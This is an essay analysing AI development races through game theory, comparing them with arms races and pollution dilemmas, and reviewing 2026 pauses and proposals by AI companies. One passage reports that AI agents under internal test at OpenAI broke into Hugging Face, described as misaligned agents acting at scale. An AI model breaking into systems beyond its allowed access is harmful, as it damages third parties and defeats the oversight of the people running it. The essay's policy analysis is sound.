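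Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett explains this apparent counterexample by arguing that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. By his account, cooperation therefore added little to what countries would have gained by acting alone.

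Poorer countries still had less reason to ban the chemicals, though side payments can help with this. Production could also move to countries outside the treaty, which the treaty helps prevent by restricting trade between members and non-members.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, resembled the Montreal Protocol in several ways but had nothing to deter free-riding. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that stricter limits would not have made such a treaty more effective unless it also enforced participation and compliance.

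Trade restrictions might not have saved Kyoto. Cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than replacing a few industrial chemicals, so the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols differed in their payoffs as well as their penalties. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter for the climate may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate, linked agreements for individual gases. Governments did something similar in 2016, when they extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases that Kyoto also covered.

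### Does the threat of catastrophe help?

If everyone knows that one more step leads to disaster, self-interest may be enough to stop them. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Participants played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players could propose a target and pledge contributions beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

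If each player gives 15 chips, the group just reaches the threshold and each pays €6. A player who gives less saves at most €6 but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody gains by deviating. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, which makes the game resemble a stag hunt. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Their cooperation collapsed, and catastrophe became almost unavoidable. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, made little difference.

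Cooperation collapses because uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Within the uncertain range, each chip contributed lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. With the direct return of €0.05, the player gets back €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The group as a whole gets back €2 per chip, so it would do best if players contributed all their chips.

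A narrower range makes each chip more likely to be the decisive one. With these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its price to its buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of such a dividing line. Better science might therefore have no effect on cooperation until the remaining uncertainty was quite small. The stakes in these experiments were a few euros, so the results are better evidence about the incentives than about how governments would respond to a real catastrophe.

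### How the two dilemmas differ

A new weapon mainly harms the rival, but pollution also harms the polluter, who therefore has some reason to hold back even without an agreement. Each of the five factories stops at 8.5 units instead of 10 because of the damage it does to itself. In the case of the ozone layer, this kind of self-interest was enough for the industrial countries to hold back. In the arms race where a lead is worth 4 per unit, only the cost of the weapons limits how much a state builds.

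Only the lead matters in that race, so the best joint choice is to have no weapons. A factory's savings do not depend on whether it emits more than its neighbors, and some emissions are worth their damage, so the best joint choice is 2.5 rather than zero. Arms negotiators can therefore aim for equal reductions that leave both sides as secure as before, while pollution negotiators have to agree on how much each polluter gives up. The distinction is less clear when polluters compete for customers, because a firm that pays for cleaner production may lose business to one that does not.

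An arms race needs only two states, and a state that secretly keeps its weapons can threaten all those that disarmed. Pollution problems often involve many parties, each of which has little effect alone. A small polluter that stays outside a treaty does little damage unless the group is close to a threshold, but many parties can decide to stay out for this same reason.

The two dilemmas also differ in what each side can observe. In an arms race, a government usually knows who its rival is but not how much the rival has built. With pollution, anyone can measure the total in the air or water, but it is harder to identify the source. In 2018, scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, were rising. It took further work to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

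Parties also respond to each other in opposite ways in the two models. In Richardson's equations, a country builds more arms when its rival does and fewer when its rival cuts back, so both build-ups and restraint spread. In the simplest stock-pollution equilibrium, countries emit less when others have emitted more. Pollution therefore does not spiral upwards in the same way, but if one country cuts its emissions alone, others partly offset the cut by emitting more.

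Retaliation is also much harder to target in a pollution dilemma than in an arms race. A state can aim new weapons at the rival that broke an agreement. But if one of the five factories breaks the joint plan and another retaliates by going back to 8.5 units, the cheat loses 9, and so does each of the three factories that did nothing wrong. Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol mostly avoid this problem because they mainly harm the countries that stay out.

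## Which game does AI development resemble?

AI development has features of both dilemmas. A lead has value, as in an arms race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), lists possible gains for the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. These include influence over technical standards, new markets, diplomatic leverage and military advantage.

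As with pollution, an AI accident could harm everyone, including the developer that caused it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give older examples of weapons programmes that endangered their own side. Criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed, and pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories.

Like a factory, an AI developer also makes something useful. A new medicine helps patients even if a rival finds the same one a month later, whereas a weapon loses much of its value once the other side has it too. The arms-race comparison therefore fits best when most of the gain comes from being ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) combines both dilemmas in one model and separates the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of imposing a hazard on others. A third part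 of the model is discounting, which means that developers give less weight to the future than to the present.

### Adding a catastrophe to the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers can each race, developing AI at full speed, or pace, advancing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. Without any risk of catastrophe, their payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the prisoner's dilemma. A catastrophe would instead leave each with −10, but there is no risk of one if both pace.

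If one developer races while the other paces, and the risk is p, the racer's expected payoff is 5(1 − p) − 10p, or 5 − 15p. If it paced too, its payoff would be 3. Racing is therefore worse than pacing once p exceeds 2/15, or about 13 percent.

| | No risk | 20% if anyone races | 20% if one races, 30% if both do | 10% if one races, 30% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing while the other paces | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
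| Both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Pacing while the other races | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | No dilemma: pacing is always best | Chicken |

If there is a 20 percent risk whenever anyone races, a developer that expects the other to pace will pace too, because its payoff is 3 from pacing and 2 from racing. If it expects the other to race, it will also race, because the risk is the same either way and racing raises its payoff from −2 to −1.2. It should pace if it is more than 44 percent confident that the other will. This threshold rises to 77 percent if the risk is 15 percent, and falls to 22 percent if the risk is 30 percent.

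If a second racer raises the risk from 20 to 30 percent, a developer no longer gains by joining the race, because its payoff would be −2.3 instead of −2. Pacing is then best whatever the rival does. The switch happens when the risk with two racers passes about 27 percent. But if a single racer creates only a 10 percent risk, each developer wants to race while the other holds back, as in Chicken.

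The same four payoffs can produce any of the games, depending on the risk. Researchers who model the AI race disagree mainly about how much winning is worth, how the risk is shared and what each side believes.

### How much is winning worth?

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries, each of which chooses careful or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receive a benefit A. The other receives a smaller benefit B from using the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

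Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are in a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game. Which game they are in depends on the prize as well as the danger. If the country that came second got 8 instead of 2, accelerating would gain only 0.5, and even a loss of 1 would make mutual restraint stable.

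The fear of coming second matters here because one country builds AGI even if both are careful. It matters less if a joint pause means that nobody builds it. If the pause is worth 0, victory W and catastrophe −D, a state that breaks the pause expects (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the probability of catastrophe. This is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula does not include the payoff from losing to a rival. This is a good reason to deny that the AI race must be a prisoner's dilemma, at least for people who regard catastrophe as far worse than victory is good.

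The fear of losing still makes cooperation harder, because it increases the trust that a stag hunt requires. In the table's 20 percent case, if falling behind is worth −5 rather than 0 when no catastrophe occurs, a developer has to be 83 percent confident that the other will pace, up from 44 percent. Two governments could agree that they are in a stag hunt and still have no realistic way to reach the good outcome.

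A model in which each country only chooses between two speeds may also understate the hostility between them. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and the possibility of a preemptive strike both strengthen the competition. Root finds that repeating the game also makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous technology.

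Abraham and colleagues get a more hopeful result when the game is repeated. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress. In the example where accelerating brings a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, suppose each country keeps to one speed throughout. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is stable as long as a careful country earns at least 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating. The difference must be at least 1 at a 50 percent chance and 9 at 90 percent. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Careful development must also earn more than accelerating until AGI arrives, which is doubtful if customers prefer the most capable product.

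The countries can do better if they respond to each other's choices. If each would respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently, both can keep taking care as long as mutual care brings higher returns than mutual acceleration and AGI is far enough away.

### Does a second racer add to the danger?

The bleakest result comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, who argues that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. It pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a working system worth V. Otherwise both states lose D. In the simplest case the follower gets nothing if the system works, but it shares the catastrophe if it doesn't:

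Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of working and costs 8 to deploy. A state would rather lead than follow whenever the prize exceeds 10, however large the catastrophic loss D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 35 if D is 100, or 260 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 10 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that refrains from striking survives, so a worse war is a stronger deterrent.

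Tan's comparison assumes that someone will deploy. In the table, this means comparing "both race" with "pacing while the other races", and racing is the better of those two in the stag hunt as well. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race has started, whereas he studies a race already under way. The two results are compatible, but they lead to different advice because they rest on different assumptions about whether a rival can still be persuaded to stop.

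The cancellation is also exact only if the rival would deploy at the same moment. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, so a delay has some value even if the rival then deploys first. A bigger catastrophe would then do more to deter deployment. If waiting raised the chance of a working system from 80 to 85 percent, a state would deploy only for a prize above about 16 when D is 100, and above about 73 when D is 1,000.

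The follower's share of the prize also matters. With D at 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets at least 42 percent, because coming second is then not much worse than coming first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all economically important areas. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. A second racer adds to the danger because a pausing state can still win. If the states are evenly matched and racing raises a state's chance of beating a pausing rival from 50 to 82 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent with one racer and 15 percent with two.

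The paper compares the harm of a catastrophe with the benefit of a safe victory. If the winner takes everything, two evenly matched states race as long as the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, both racing and pausing are stable, and the states need to trust each other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

These boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. If the technology is more uncertain, so that racing raises the chance of victory only to 68 percent, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe victory, the boundaries are about 0.8 and 5.9.

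When one state is well ahead, it may be the only one to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does.

The pause in this model is unusually attractive because it removes all risk and one of the states still ends up with superintelligence. That makes it closer to careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see the potential loss as larger, citing opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how much a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the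 Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be developed safely.

### How much safety would competitors give up?

Real developers have more options than racing or pausing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

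Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers defeat as bad as disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit. Raising the limit makes skill matter more and corner-cutting matter less. With a limit of 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

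| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows them all | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity increases the danger because it makes victory more valuable. Extra teams increase it because each team is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to cause the disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the expected harm from that cut shrinks as the number of rivals grows.

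More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If the limit is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that development is safest when no team knows its position in the race. A team without that knowledge chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to stay in the race. If all teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a small advantage also cuts corners, while one with a large advantage can be careful. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

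The risks are this high partly because, under the assumed payoffs, no team considers disaster worse than losing to its bitterest enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption, which is one reason they find restraint possible in more cases.

A close race is not always the most dangerous kind. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states gain technical knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the technology, or deploy a more powerful but riskier version. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not deploy the riskier version until it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is only slightly behind will deploy it, and the risk falls when that laggard catches up.

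Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race in which a runner far behind gives up, while one slightly behind is tempted to take a shortcut. On this account, US export controls on advanced chips could increase the risk if they left a hostile rival slightly behind instead of far behind.

They also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, because states respond by deploying riskier versions. The payoffs in the table show how. Suppose two developers are pacing because racing carries a 20 percent risk, and safety researchers then cut that risk to 10 percent. Racing becomes the dominant choice, the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10 percent, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 3 to −0.1. Once both are racing, further safety improvements do reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that improvements always help beyond a certain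 level of safety.

### What does each side believe?

Developers act on the risk they perceive, and their estimates may differ. Suppose one believes that racing carries a 5 percent risk and the other believes it carries 20 percent. The optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist would prefer that both proceed cautiously, but if the optimist races, its best response is to race too. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race, unless the pessimist believes that joining would add substantially to the danger.

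Two pessimists can have a similar problem if each trusts its own system more than the other's. Tan calls the extra reason to go first a "saviour premium". Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's only 70 percent. If catastrophe means a loss of 100, going first reduces the expected loss by 10. In the example where deployment means a loss of 8, the developer would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. This motive gets stronger the more the developer fears catastrophe.

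Two rivals can each act on the belief that their own system is the safer one, even though at most one of them can be right. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

He also argues that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would not stop the race and could speed it up if each side thought itself the safer one. In the table, an accident that raised both developers' estimate of the risk from 10 to 20 percent would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But that would help only if each developer then became confident that the other would hold back, and an accident that each blamed on the other's carelessness might make them less confident of that.

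### Is AI unlike climate change?

The factories in the valley harmed themselves as well as their neighbors, but ignored only the damage to their neighbors. The pollution comparison can therefore include an AI catastrophe, which would also harm the developer that caused it. Tan similarly distinguishes this kind of harm from the usual externality, where all the harm falls on third parties. In Tan's model, each state counts its own loss of D but not the other's equal loss, which leaves out half of the total loss of 2D. Both dilemmas involve the same error, which gets worse as more people are exposed.

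A more important difference is that AI developers gain from being first, while the factories in the pollution dilemma did not. If a developer waits, it may lose the market or, in the extreme models, its country may lose its independence.

Harm can also add up differently in an AI race than in a pollution dilemma. A factory in the valley had as much reason to hold back when the others polluted as when they didn't. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the first racer creates all the danger and the second adds none, much as a single polluter can spoil a lake. The excuse that others will do it anyway is therefore weak for greenhouse gases, but it has some force for AI if a second racer adds little risk.

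Climate change also leaves more time to respond than AI development does. Countries can observe the stock of carbon dioxide and adjust their emissions for decades. In most of these models of AI development, the first success or disaster ends the game, so a country that kept its promise might never get the chance to retaliate against one that didn't.

In other respects, cooperation looks easier on AI than on climate. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-state model by noting that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, and a few parties can reach an agreement more easily than nearly two hundred can. But nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes dangerous, and uncertainty about a threshold destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment.

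The climate comparison thus works better for harms that build up from many developers' actions, such as the spread of tools that criminals can misuse. It works less well for a single catastrophe caused by the winner of a race, because it leaves out the prize for winning and overstates how much each extra participant adds to the damage.

### Is racing justified?

When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, responded that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced plans for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. It argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues).

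Some arguments for speed do not depend on beating a rival. Sarah Kreps argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Faster progress could also benefit both sides, for example through earlier medical treatments. Suppose mutual racing is worth 4 to each developer instead of 1 if nothing goes wrong. As long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 7 percent, both are then better off racing than pacing, so there is no dilemma to solve.

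The argument about China is a strong one against pausing alone. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a developer that slows down while the other races gets the worst outcome. But the argument does not count against a joint pause that both sides can verify. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because, in all the games they analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

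Others defend racing by arguing that a careful developer should build advanced AI before a reckless one does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that developers willing to abandon safety may get there first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if two teams are equally capable, the one that takes more precautions loses. To win, the more careful team must either have a large enough lead to offset its precautions or give up some of the safety that justified its taking part.

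The value of winning is also uncertain. According to Roussel and colleagues, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country might even do better by coming second and building on the winner's work. The less winning is worth, the weaker the case for racing, whatever the level of risk.

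Racing is easiest to justify when the rival will race regardless and a second racer adds little danger. It is hard to tell from a rival's behaviour whether it would race regardless, because a government that sees its competitor accelerating has good reason to accelerate too, even if it would have preferred a joint pause. Each country could then cite the other's acceleration as evidence that restraint was never possible.

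## Can competing AI developers slow down without being forced to?

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses its speed once, so it never learns whether its rival would have slowed down too. Real developers can slow down for a few months, watch what the others do and speed up again if nobody follows. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. Both firms care only about profit, and no government limits them.

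### A race against safety

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a pause stops its progress but doesn't reverse it. Safety represents the state of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, and the readiness of institutions. It advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

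There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further ahead. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

exp(αA − βB).

Each developer's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

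This model includes a pollution problem within an arms race. Each firm's progress harms the other, as a new weapon does. The gap between the leading firm's progress and progress on safety acts like a stock pollutant, because it remains dangerous after the race stops. If safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, then after a year of racing both firms have to pause for a year before safety catches up. If the risk of disaster is 8 percent a year throughout, the chance of disaster over the two years is 15 percent, and about half of that comes from the pause.

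The excess danger depends only on the leading firm, unlike the harm from carbon dioxide, which grows with each emitter's output. A second firm racing at the same level adds no danger, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

### What slowing down costs

Take the simplest case, in which the risk is the same however far the leader is above safety. The firms discount future profits at 0.2 a year, their profits grow by 0.1 a year when both race, and safety advances at speed 0.5. If both start level with safety and pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 0.05 a year and there is no risk. The value to each firm, as a multiple of its current annual profit, is

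both pace: 1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67

both race: 1/(0.2 − 0.1 + risk).

Racing is worth 7.69 when the risk is 3 percent a year and 5.56 when it is 8 percent. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the risk is 5 percent a year.

These joint values compare what each firm gets when both do the same thing, so they do not determine what a firm would choose for itself. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs for that choice, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent.

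| Risk per year above safety | Both pace | Both race | Which can be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.67 | 7.69 | Racing |
| 8% | 6.67 | 5.56 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 6.67 | 4.55 | Pacing |

The cutoffs reflect what a firm gives up by slowing down. If it paces for a year instead of racing, it ends up with half a unit less capability, which lowers all its later profits by about 10 percent. If its rival slows down too, the rival's lower capability restores about 5 percent, leaving a net loss of about 5 percent. In return, the firm avoids a year's risk of disaster. If that risk is 8 percent, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival does the same.

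A firm that slows down alone may not avoid the risk. If a rival is level with it and keeps racing, the rival will still push the technology beyond what is safe. Only a firm with a lead can make the industry safer by itself, and only until the rival catches up. Both firms can therefore go on racing at 8 percent although each would prefer that both pace, as in a stag hunt.

When the risk of disaster is 3 percent a year, the firms have no dilemma between themselves, because both earn more by racing. But that risk adds up to about 26 percent over ten years, and the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. The harm to everyone else is an externality, like the factories' damage to their neighbors. Either the firms would need to care about other people's losses or a government would have to make them pay for the risk, and trust between the firms would not help. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms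 would race in fewer cases if they counted some of the losses to society.

### Who waits for whom?

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits. Both then advance in step with safety. The leader gives up its lead to get a safe future. With an 8 percent risk, a leader that is level with safety would wait up to about five and a half years for its rival. If catching up would take longer, the leader prefers to race and keep its lead.

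Firms can also start slowing down too late. If both firms' capabilities are already ahead of safety, they still face the risk while they wait for safety to catch up, and they earn less than they would by racing. In the same example, they pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. Otherwise they keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started closer to safety.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier because the firms then sacrifice less growth. If safety advanced at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 3 and 6 percent, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at 8 percent. The reverse could happen if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose AI tools raise the firms' maximum speed by half while safety work stays as slow as before. The cutoffs then rise to 10 and 20 percent, and at 8 percent both firms race. (If faster development also raised the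 risk, it would partly offset this.)

### When rivals hide their progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is, but AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and risky only after a delay. A firm can race in secret for the length of the delay, and it keeps the lead it has built when its rival finds out and starts racing too.

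With the numbers above and a risk of 5.5 percent, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is shorter than about eight months. At 6 percent, the limit is about 17 months. Above the upper cutoff of 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay is, because the danger alone is enough of a deterrent.

Some proposals for slowing down could make this problem worse. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back capabilities would lengthen the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies and track their internal progress.

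The assumption that a model is harmless until its release looks too optimistic. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, points out that the agents were running on an unreleased model. If internal models are dangerous too, secrecy about them hides some of the risk as well as some of the competition.

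### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy matches the model, in which a firm without a lead cannot reduce the danger by stopping alone, but it also costs the company less than the old one.

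In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company gives up nothing by making such an offer until the others accept, so the offer alone is weak evidence that the company would stop. It could still help in the middle region of the model, where each firm is willing to slow down if it expects the other to.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking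 Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

OpenAI went further and stopped some of its own work. In August, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

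On 12 September, between these two pauses, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. His plan begins by giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

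Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the model, this corresponds to a speed close to g. He also argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then. If he is right, safety progress depends partly on having capable models to study, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that it advances at a fixed speed. A developer that slowed down too early would then also hold back safety research.

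OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within days to let in outside evaluators too. Their access makes cheating easier to detect but does not itself slow anyone down. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this access has been narrower than promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### Six weeks and a ceiling

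On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

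According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic was moving more than a hundred employees to safety-related work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Moving staff slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work at the same time, which the firms in the model cannot do.

Anthropic also decided not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes such a delay alongside risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a broader limit on the pace of development. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

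Amodei also describes how competition could reward caution. Job candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety practices tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become more interested in the same practices. If customers and recruits care enough about safety, slowing down hurts a company less than the lost capability alone would. Amodei admits that this "Race to the Top" works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

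A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman did not propose a delay to match Anthropic's. They wrote that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. This is the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

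They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI has promised to publish its own results. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the published figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

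The danger in the model depends on the gap between capability and safety, so firms would need to know both, even if they could measure capability perfectly. Nobody has a comparable measure of safety. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what an AI model is doing, which would be a partial substitute.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

A US company may slow down on its own with little antitrust risk, but an agreement between rivals to do so might be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output.

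Commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but Felstead notes that they also help prove that the companies have an agreement. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell it when to stop. These contracts would be easier to defend in court, though one company's failed test could still restrict another's output.

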